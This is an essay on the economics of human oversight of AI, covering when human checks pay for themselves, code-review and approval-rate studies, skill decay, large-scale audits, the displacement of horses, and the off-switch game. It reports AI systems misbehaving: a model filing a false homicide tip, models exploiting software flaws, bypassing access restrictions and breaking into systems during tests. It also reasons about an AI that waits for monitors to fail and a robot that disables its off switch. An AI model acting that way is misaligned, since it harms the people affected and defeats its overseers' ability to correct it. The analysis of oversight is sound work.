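Recent results fit that prediction so far, though the human lead has gone. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasters, on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025. The news agency AFP reported that AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, in September 2026.

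Combining forecasts works well when two forecasters are equally accurate. If their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + r)/2. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.77 between AI models, so adding a second, equally accurate AI reduces the error by about 12%. If the correlation between a person's errors and the AI's were 0.2, as it typically is between two people, adding an equally accurate person would reduce the error by 40%.

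The benefit shrinks quickly as the AI becomes more accurate than the person, much as oversight succeeded less often in Engels and colleagues' games when the capability gap was larger. If the correlation stays at 0.2 and each forecast gets the best possible weight, adding a person whose typical error is twice the AI's reduces the mean squared error by 9%. If the person's typical error is four times the AI's, the reduction is 0.3%, and at five times the person's forecast adds nothing. In *The Turing Valley*, the value of a person's time also depends on where the AI is weak, so accuracy alone can misstate it. But a forecaster who reduces the error by 0.3% would be worth adding only if they cost very little or the decision were very important.

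## When does human supervision cost more than it adds?

Whether a small improvement in a decision is worth having depends on what it costs and how much is at stake. A human check of an AI's action pays for itself when

p × q × L > t + d + w.

On the left, p is the chance that the action is wrong, q is the chance that the person catches the error, and L is the loss that catching it avoids. On the right, t is the cost of the reviewer's time, d is the cost of the delay, and w is the average harm from changing actions that were right.

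### What a check is worth

Suppose an AI makes an error in 0.1% of its actions, each error costs $1,000, and a reviewer who charges $2 a check catches half of the errors. Checking a random action saves 0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $0.50, on average, which is less than the $2 fee.

Now suppose a filter flags 1% of the actions, and these include 60% of the errors. A flagged action has a 6% chance of being wrong, so checking it saves $30 on average. Over a million actions, checking everything would cost $2 million and save $500,000, while checking only the flagged actions would cost $20,000 and save $300,000.

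| What the reviewer checks | Chance of an error | Cost of an error | Value of a $2 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random action | 0.1% | $1,000 | $0.50 |
| A flagged action | 6% | $1,000 | $30 |
| A flagged action, after errors fall a hundredfold | 0.06% | $1,000 | $0.30 |
| The same, with more at stake | 0.06% | $1,000,000 | $300 |

Once errors are a hundred times rarer, checking even a flagged action pays only when an error costs more than about $6,700. If the reviewer also wrongly blocks 1% of sound actions, at a cost of $100 each time, every check costs about $1 more. That hardly matters when checking a flagged action is worth $30, but when it is worth only $0.30, the reviewer does more harm than good even if they work for free.

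A superior AI makes fewer errors, so p is smaller, and q is probably smaller too, because the remaining errors are harder for people to see. But L may grow, since people give more important work to an AI they trust. In the last row of the table, the higher stakes outweigh the drop in errors, provided the reviewer still catches half of them.

How well an AI flags cases for human review can matter more than small differences in its accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of medical records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. For each system, they looked for the rule that would meet a reliability target with the least human review, then tested it on new cases. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review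 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

### How much checking slows the work

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, including five hours of steps that people will keep doing. An AI that does the rest ten times faster cuts the total to 14.5 hours, and one that does it a hundred times faster cuts it to just under six. Even an infinitely fast AI can't get it below five hours, so the project can run at most 20 times faster. If the human steps took a fraction h of the original time, the maximum speed-up is 1/h, a case of Amdahl's law from computer engineering. To make the project 100 times faster, people would have to cut their five hours to one or less.

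This limit applies when the AI has to wait for an answer. A company with many separate projects can hire more reviewers, which costs more but doesn't slow any of the projects down. More reviewers don't help when a single process moves too fast for anyone to follow. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes military systems that shorten the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds. A person may still give the order, but has little time to look for reasons against the strike.

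### Cheap to automate, expensive to verify

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) sets out the model that MIT Sloan described, in which the cost of automating work falls much faster than the cost of verifying it. The two costs divide work into four zones.

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
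| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The first popular AI products produced chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge in seconds. Longer and more important tasks are harder to judge, and Catalini and colleagues expect the Runaway Risk Zone to grow as AI takes them on. They also expect companies to use AI there without verifying its work, because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk.

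A company may skip a worthwhile human check if other people would bear most of the losses it prevents. Suppose a check costs $2 and prevents $30 of losses on average, but the company would pay only 5% of those losses. The check is then worth $1.50 to the company, so the company skips it. Competition adds to the pressure to skip checks, but a company without rivals would make the same calculation. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make companies pay for the harm their AIs do.

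The supply of human verifiers may shrink too. People learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, so automating entry-level jobs also removes the training that future experts need. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop. They also describe a Codifier's Curse, in which senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for the AIs that will replace them.

Having AIs check other AIs would avoid the shortage of people, but Catalini and colleagues distrust this solution because AIs can miss the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 between leading models, which supports this concern.

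A cheap check can still be worth buying even if it misses most errors. Suppose an AI check costs one cent, seldom raises a false alarm, and catches 44% of errors, the share that a second AI with that correlation disputed in the earlier example. Checking a random action is then worth $0.44, so the owner should have the AI check all million actions. But the owner shouldn't treat its approval as proof that an action is safe.

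The model's central claim is that people's capacity to verify AI's work limits how much value the economy can get from AI. That is plausible as long as AI's unchecked work is unreliable. Scarcity makes human checks expensive, but it doesn't make them useful. If a superior AI's unchecked work were better than work that people had checked and corrected, companies could drop the checks and the limit would disappear.

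### Twice the output, half the scrutiny

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

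The company kept up mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The steady number of comments suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to give, although a reviewer who approves without comment may have read carefully and found nothing to add.

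The company seems to have lost little so far from the missing reviews. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the missing reviews were not worth doing. He and colleagues are more cautious, because their measures don't capture outages, undiscovered defects, or code that will be hard to maintain. They also found that human review still slowed things down. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than similar changes without AI.

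The pattern is less clear in open-source software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removes that gap. Among people who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate dropped below 30%. However, only about half of their changes were reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so they were already less inclined to wait for a review.

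Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This doesn't show that AI review is useless, because the most overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt it. One company, StrongDM, has gone further and instructs its agents that humans must not review the code at all.

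### How often people approve what an agent asks

According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, and engineers approve it. The protection their approval offers depends on how often they would notice a dangerous change.

The best figures on this come from Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since 97% of the requests may be harmless.

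In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

If an owner already has the automated check, q in the cost rule is the share of the errors missed by the check that a person would catch. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had stopped six of those, or about 5%. Using both the check and the testers would have blocked 89.6% of dangerous commands, up from 89.0% with the check alone.

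Anthropic has a commercial interest in letting its agent work without interruption. The testers were not protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

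People pay more attention when they judge a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, although many of them probably do so because they changed their minds or have different tastes, not because the plan contains an error. This suggests asking people fewer, larger questions. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and small-team subscriptions, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

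Someone who can't stop errors may still take the blame for them. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A company might find such an approver worth paying even if q were zero, because the approver reduces the company's share of the loss without preventing any of it.

### Keeping people able to check

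Supervising AI may make people worse at supervising it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails.

They add that users' carelessness could affect how the AI behaves, because developers often train and evaluate AI on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads well, the AI may learn to write confident summaries that discourage a closer look.

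The evidence that people lose skills this way is still thin. In the colonoscopy study, doctors found precancerous growths in fewer unassisted procedures after AI became routine. But Margondai and colleagues note that the number of growths found per procedure and the detection of advanced ones did not clearly decline, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Aviation offers some support. A study of 126 airline pilots, cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), found that recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience was.

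Gan and Gan also show why a well-run organisation might knowingly let its staff's skills decline. As an automated checker improves, human skill prevents fewer additional errors while the checker is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In their numerical example, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when the checker first fails, because staff have had no routine practice. With a less informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%.

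By those figures, the better checker catches more errors overall unless it is not working more than about 19% of the time. This assumes that errors are equally likely whether or not the checker is working. That assumption would fail for an AI that wanted to hide something from its overseers, because it would wait until the checker stopped working.

Some regulators already require practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar measures for people who oversee AI, including regular work without AI, enforced breaks, and errors planted in the AI's output to test whether reviewers notice them.

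These measures make supervision more expensive. A reviewer who spends one day in five practising without AI costs 25% more per check, unless the practice also produces something useful. The measures also can't prepare anyone to take over work that only a superior AI can do.

### Samples and audits instead of approvals

Overseers can check a random sample of actions instead of approving each one, and use it to judge the AI as a whole. If a random sample of 3,000 actions out of a million contains no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all the actions are wrong. At $2 a check, this costs $6,000. Each check is worth only $0.50 as a way to catch errors, but the whole sample also helps the owner decide whether to keep using the AI. If the overseers notice only half of the errors, finding none in the sample lets them be equally confident only that the error rate is below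 about 0.2%. The sample provides no evidence about errors that none of them could recognise.

Audits also come after the fact, so they work best for mistakes that people can still undo. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the model was assigned to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

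The delay did little damage because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Discovering a leaked password or a deleted database 72 days later would be much too late.

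AI can make audits far larger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines security tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because the tests were mistakenly connected to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 records found three incidents. It missed another from January, which Anthropic found only while gathering records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI.

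The company then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. At one minute per record, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read those. The new search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

This is a flagged check on a huge scale, at a cost human reviewers could never match. Catalini and colleagues distrust this arrangement, however, because Claude was looking for misbehaviour by Claude. It is reassuring that Claude found the four known incidents again, but this doesn't show how many unknown ones it would miss.

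### Rare errors with very large losses

In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. That is about 1,500 orders a second, so nobody could have approved them one by one. But someone could have checked the software before the firm installed it. If a $2,000 check has a 50% chance of catching an error that would cost $460 million, it pays if more than one installation in 115,000 contains such an error. A firm should therefore check every change of this kind, even if almost all are fine.

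By the same arithmetic, human checks on a very reliable AI are worthwhile wherever a single error could be disastrous. But when the possible loss is large enough, almost any precaution is worth its cost, so the owner has to ask which one prevents the most harm for the money. If $2,000 buys either a person who catches 5% of the errors that existing checks miss or additional AI checks that catch 20% of them, the AI checks are the better buy. People are worth including when they catch errors that AIs share, or when they are harder for a dishonest AI to recruit than another AI would be.

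People can also check an AI system once instead of checking each thing it does. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such a review, in which six people spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They found substantial problems, including that the argument didn't define "severe harm". They also disputed the premise that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do such harm, citing Knight Capital's loss, which required none.

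The review took about four person-months. At $20,000 a month, that is $80,000, or less than a hundredth of a cent per action for a model that takes a billion actions. Human review of this kind can stay affordable however fast the AI works. Its value still depends on q, which is very hard to measure for disasters that have never happened. Planting errors, as in the Claude Code test, measures how often people catch problems that other people have thought of, but not how often they would catch one that only a superior AI could devise.

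## What does the displacement of horses show?

An employer stops using a worker who costs more than the work is worth, and the working horse is the best-known example. Horses prospered through most of a century of new machinery, then lost nearly all their work to engines, even though they probably still had a comparative advantage in something. Their history explains well how a job can disappear, but it explains less about control because horses never had any.

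### Seventy good years with the railway

Railways took work from coach horses at first, but horses overall gained from them for about 70 years. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a forum post by the economist Tim H, notes that 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one in 1833, after the railway had opened. But trains couldn't deliver to the door. Carrying people and goods to and from the stations created so much work that the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In *A Farewell to Alms*, the economic historian Gregory Clark (2006) says the total number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. By 1924 fewer than two million were left.

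The number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026). Engines displaced them in cities first. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules off farms fell from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. The number on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The table combines later counts from *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) with Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of tractors' share of pulling power on farms.

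| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 97% |

From Kilby's figure of 26.5 million in 1915, the population had fallen 71% by 1950 and 88% by 1960. Tim H gives 70% and 85%.

For decades horses and tractors worked on the same farms. Early petrol tractors could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops, and a 1915 sales booklet told farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. In 1940 four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. Then better tractors took over the light jobs too. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a US Department of Agriculture study, found that by 1956 horse-drawn machines planted only about 12% of the acreage sown with corn and cotton planters.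 Two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year.

In 1930, horses and tractors worked well together on thousands of farms, but that didn't mean farms would keep needing horses. Similarly, the success of teams of people and AI today shows that AI still has gaps that people can fill, but not how long those gaps will last.

### The price of oats

The economist Wassily Leontief made the horse a standard example in debates about automation. In a 1983 chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, reprinted by Fabius Maximus (2015), he argued that the first industrial revolution made workers more important because somebody had to control and guide the new machines. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same history as a precedent for people controlling AI. Leontief concluded instead that the role that protected people then is now at risk, because guiding a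 machine is mental work, and computers replace people in mental work as engines replaced them in physical work.

He expected lower wages to help only for a while. A farmer could delay buying a tractor by cutting the horses' ration of oats, but tractors could keep improving after rations had been cut as far as possible. According to Clark, there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed, let alone for breeding a replacement.

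Tim H uses an example to show why comparative advantage doesn't prevent displacement. A horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up five ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up ten, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. On a farm with three acres to plough each day, having the horse plough one of them frees the tractor to haul another ten ton-miles. If hauling earns 20 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds $2 a day. If the horse costs $3 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

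The same numbers also limit how much the horse can be worth. It does a fifth of a tractor's daily ploughing, so if the farmer can hire a second tractor for $10 a day, the horse's work is worth at most $2 a day. The economist Pascual Restrepo derives a similar result for people and AI: as computing power grows, wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work.

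Cheaper feed might have saved the horse, and the price of hay did halve between 1910 and 1930. But a horse also needs a stable, a vet and a good deal of the farmer's time, and Tim H suspects that this is why horses were still displaced. US officials estimated that tractors saved farmers 760 million hours of animal care in 1944, compared with the years around 1920. Horses also used land that could feed people. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres, and between 1880 and 1920 draft animals consumed the output of roughly 22% of harvested US cropland.

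Leontief's forecast for people has not come true so far. US unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and has mostly been far lower since. This shows that the computers of his time were more like railways than tractors, because they took over some tasks and created others. The low unemployment doesn't refute his account of what a general substitute would do.

In a 1979 article, *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief also warned against a misleading statistic, the harvest per horse, which rose as tractors replaced horses. American farmers harvested about as much cropland in 1960 as in 1920 with an eighth of the horses, but no horse had become eight times as valuable. A company in which one person approves a million AI actions a day could likewise report enormous output per overseer, and that figure would keep rising as the company dismissed overseers, until it had none left.

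### The minimum cost of a competent overseer

A human overseer also has a minimum cost, which includes more than pay. Suppose a reviewer won't work for less than $60,000 a year, needs training that costs $200,000 and stays useful for ten years, and spends one day in five practising without AI to stay competent. The reviewer then costs $80,000 a year for 1,600 hours of checking, or $50 an hour. If delaying the AI's work during checks costs another $10 an hour, the total is $60 an hour, or $6 a check at ten checks an hour.

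A human reviewer's role ends when a check is worth less than the reviewer needs to earn for making it. A check's worth depends on the losses it prevents, as in the cost rule, but it is also capped by the price of a substitute, as the worth of a horse's work was. If an AI can make an equally good check for five cents, the owner has no reason to pay a person more, however much is at stake. The reviewer may still have the comparative advantage in checking, but that doesn't guarantee enough pay to live on.

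Pay cuts can't close such a gap, because training and delay would still cost $2.25 per check even if the reviewer worked for nothing. Paying overseers less is like feeding horses cheaper hay, in that the other costs of keeping them stay the same.

Clark's remark about breeding also applies to training reviewers. Once the company has paid to train a reviewer, each check costs it only $4.75 in pay and delay. If a check is worth $5, the company does best to keep its experienced reviewers and train no new ones. Oversight would then look healthy until those reviewers retired. Something similar probably happened on farms. In 1940, the number of horses and mules taken by inspected slaughterhouses was only 6% of the number that disappeared from farms, so farmers must have reduced their herds largely by not replacing animals that died.

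This assumes that the AI's check is as good as a person's. An owner who doesn't trust AI checkers can't buy the same protection for five cents, so a human check that prevents $300 of losses on average is well worth its $6 cost. The comparison with horses is therefore strongest for routine checking and weakest where the owner has good reason to distrust every available AI and people can still catch some of the errors.

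### Tabarrok's replies

Critics of Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI will not make labor worthless* brought up horses so often that he wrote a follow-up. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives three reasons to expect people to do better than horses did.

Tabarrok argues that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, because they were about 100 times better at everything, but that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute replaces the same number of workers in every task, so an AI that could replace ten software engineers would also replace exactly ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. AI is far better at some things than at others, so people can specialise, and more AI raises the amount each person can produce.

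The history doesn't support that contrast. Tractors were good at ploughing long before they could weed a row of corn, and horses specialised in the remaining jobs for decades. Uneven abilities guarantee someone a comparative advantage, but a buyer will still choose the machine for every job if it does each one more cheaply. Tabarrok concedes that the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises.

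His second reason is that people can use new technology, while a horse can't drive a tractor. This is his best point about oversight, because a person with an AI assistant can check work they couldn't check alone. But the person must add something to what the assistant could do without them. Albrecht, who also rejects the comparison with horses, accepts that a human wage isn't justified if a human-AI pair produces only slightly more than the AI alone.

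In the discussion below his post, Tim H uses a simple model to work out how fast the tools would have to improve. Investors can put equipment into production that involves people, with productivity H, or into fully automated production, with productivity R. With the usual assumption that labour earns two-thirds of the income from production involving people, the wage is proportional to

H^1.5 / R^0.5.

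Better automation lowers the wage because it draws equipment away from people. To keep wages steady, H must grow a third as fast as R. If R grows by 10% a year and H by 2%, wages fall by nearly 2% a year and eventually drop below the cost of living. The model covers production in general, but the same reasoning applies to oversight, where tools that help people check have to keep up, at least partly, with tools that check without them.

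Tabarrok's third reason is that people own the machines and will spend the proceeds on things that people make. This could keep many people in work even if they no longer control AI. Albrecht calculates that if 15% of spending went to goods and services with at least 30% of their value from human labour, labour would receive at least 4.5% of all spending. But the examples include elder care, live performance and therapy, and none of that spending has to go to people who supervise AI.

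Ownership is a better basis for control than employment, but it protects only the owner. Someone who owns an AI can replace the overseer they hire, as farmers replaced their horses.

### When a task needs a human act

Garicano (2025) asks "When Do Humans Become Horses?" in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* and answers that three conditions must hold at once. AI must be autonomous, so that no task requires human action. There must be more computing power than problems to use it on. And turning new needs into problems that AI can work on must cost too much to be worthwhile.

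His model builds on Ide and Talamàs's. Solving a problem is worth 1, and an AI solves a share z of the problems it attempts. While there are more problems than AIs, an AI's time is valuable, so a person who saves some of it is valuable too. Once there are more AIs than problems, some AIs sit idle and an extra one costs nothing. People then keep their jobs only if they can solve problems the AI can't, and nobody can if the AI is superior to everyone.

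Entrepreneurs can prevent this by finding more for AI to do. Suppose turning a messy need into a well-defined task costs C, which includes specifying the job, supplying the data and verifying the result. If C is less than z, entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until AI is scarce again, and using one AI costs z − C. If z is 0.9 and C is 0.5, using one AI costs 0.4, and people still earn wages.

But a positive wage may be too low to live on. If C is 0.89, using an AI costs only 0.01, and a person who knows exactly as much as the AI also earns 0.01. Garicano's model doesn't include a cost of living, the equivalent of a horse's feed, so people in it can keep their jobs at a wage that wouldn't support them. The remaining work may not be oversight either. Verification is part of C, so cheaper verification helps keep people employed even if AI does all the verifying.

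If every task instead needs a human act, whether for judgement, accountability or some physical step, human time is the bottleneck. All income then goes to labour, and nobody is unemployed however capable the AI becomes. Garicano's example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 an AI model beat radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet in 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs, because unusual cases and legal liability meant each job still needed a person.

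Those two causes may not last equally long. Unusual cases protect people less as AI improves, and not at all against an AI that outperforms them at everything. Liability can protect them for as long as legislators and courts insist on it, just as a law requiring a horse in every field would have kept horses on farms however good tractors became.

Such a law would guarantee people a role without giving them much influence. In Garicano's model, deep knowledge adds little when everyone works with free and highly capable AI, so wages differ less. An employer who needs only a human signature has little reason to pay for an expert. To produce real oversight, a law would also have to require that the person be competent, as the rules for nuclear reactor operators do.

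### Horses had no votes

Farmers chose to replace their horses and were in charge both before and after. Nobody lost control, so the example can't show how anyone might lose it. People also start from a much stronger position than horses did, because they hold authority, property and votes.

"Human beings are not horses", Leontief wrote in 1979, because they can reason and vote. In the 1983 chapter he joked that if horses had been able to join the Republican or Democratic Party, Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the defence budget. He expected voters to deal with automation through shorter working hours and public income support.

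The tractor displaced farm workers as well as horses, which allows a rough comparison. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it saved the work of at least 1.7 million farm workers, which accounts for more than a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Those workers kept their legal rights and many found other jobs, whereas horses had no rights and no other jobs to go to. Because the two groups differed in both respects, the comparison can't show whether rights alone would have been enough for people whose work nobody wanted.

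*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* warns that one group may respect another's ownership only for a time, since their relative strength can change. A paper discussed at the Hoover Institution uses the displacement of horses to argue that neither trade nor competition among superintelligent AIs would protect people from disaster. Whether institutions will keep serving people they no longer need is mainly a political question. But people, unlike horses, can write protections into law while others still depend on their work.

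The number of horses has since risen again. Kilby cites an industry survey that counted 9.2 million in the United States in 2003, most of them kept for recreation. Many of them probably live better than the plough horses of 1915, but their owners still decide how many there will be and what happens to them.

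## Do humans keep a role because they know what they want?

In *Your future job will be to keep AI on task*, Noah Smith (2026) thinks people will always have a comparative advantage in knowing what people want, and that more and more of them will earn their living by making sure AI pursues it. When tractors replaced horses, farmers still decided what counted as a well-ploughed field, and Smith expects people to keep that role with AI.

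### From checking quality to checking alignment

Smith's model for the worker of the future is Bill Lumbergh, the boss in the film *Office Space*, who pesters his engineers for paperwork. The engineers are far better than he is at the technical work, but the reports he demands keep them, however clumsily, working towards the company's goals.

When people check an AI's work today, they mostly look for errors, such as an invented reference or a program that crashes. Smith argues that as AI makes fewer errors, people will be left checking whether the work is what the customer or the company wanted. A flawless presentation is no good if it promotes the wrong product. Checking quality becomes checking alignment, and it matters as much as before. Smith expects middle managers' pay to rise relative to that of the junior staff whose output AI makes cheap. He thinks that in 10 or 20 years, keeping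 AI on task will be people's main productive function.

The term "comparative advantage" fits part of this. A woman can say in ten seconds which of two holidays she would prefer, while an AI might have to read years of her messages to make a good guess, so she probably has the lower opportunity cost in reporting her own wishes. But Lumbergh doesn't own the company, so he has to guess what its owners want when he checks the engineers' work, and an AI might guess better. Smith's argument supports a role for customers and owners, who have wishes of their own, much more than it supports the job he describes, which is checking on their behalf.

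### Prediction and judgement

Economists made a similar argument several years before ChatGPT. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) treats AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper, and argues that this makes human judgement about what an action is worth more valuable, but only for a certain kind of judgement.

In their model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one that is better in only one of two equally likely situations. The person takes the risky action half the time if the machine can tell which situation it is, and otherwise always takes the safe one. By using judgement, the person can discover a hidden benefit or cost of the risky action.

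Suppose the machine can identify the situation in 40% of cases. Out of 1,000 decisions, the person will then be about to take the risky action in 200, and noticing a hidden cost could stop them. In another 600, the machine can't identify the situation, so the person will play safe unless they notice a hidden benefit. If the machine improves to 90%, the first number rises to 450 and the second falls to 100.

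Better prediction therefore makes people more useful for spotting hidden costs and less useful for spotting hidden opportunities. In radiology, the safe choice is an invasive examination and the risky one is to wait for more symptoms. Better scans let doctors wait more often, so it becomes more valuable to notice when a particular patient shouldn't wait. This is encouraging for human control, because the person restrains a system that takes more risks as it improves. But Agrawal and colleagues also consider a person whose judgement gets worse the more situations they monitor. It may then be better to leave some of them to the machine.

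The model assumes that judgement has to come from a person. But if an AI can predict what the person would decide, judgement becomes another prediction task. In Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, the business scholars Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar argue that the last human job will be "human feedback provider", which means helping AI understand exactly what people want. They argue that even this job will end once AI understands people completely. Catalini, Hui and Wu also regard the human advantage in verification as provisional.

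### Knowing one's wishes and defining success

Smith's "always" is hard to defend if it means that people will always know their own wishes best, because that is a claim about accuracy, and better prediction could make it false. A gardener, for example, may foresee that a client who asks for a large lawn will hate mowing it by August.

The claim that people's wishes define success is easier to defend. However good the gardener's forecasts are, the garden is a success for the client only if she likes it, and no improvement in AI could change that. The value-grounding argument, as Bridgers states it, relies on this claim.

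People's wishes define success for an AI, and so give people a lasting role, only if someone has built the AI to heed those wishes. A burglar may know exactly what a householder wants, but that gives the householder no power over him. A superior AI with its own aims could likewise understand human wishes perfectly and ignore them.

Even an AI that cares only about what people want might not ask them. A gardener who has worked for the same client for twenty years can plant the right roses without calling the client first. Human wishes are therefore a reason for human control only if the AI would serve those wishes better by consulting people than by predicting what they want. Whether people have a right to be consulted anyway is a question about legitimacy.

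### An AI that lets people switch it off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when such an AI would leave the decision to a person. A robot's only goal is to do what is best for a particular human, but it isn't sure how good a certain action would be for her. It can act without permission, for instance by disabling its off switch, propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

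Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the robot simply acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to a person who never makes a mistake, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong choice at rate e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

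This exceeds 2 when e is below 0.4. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more certain that the action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Deferring pays if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

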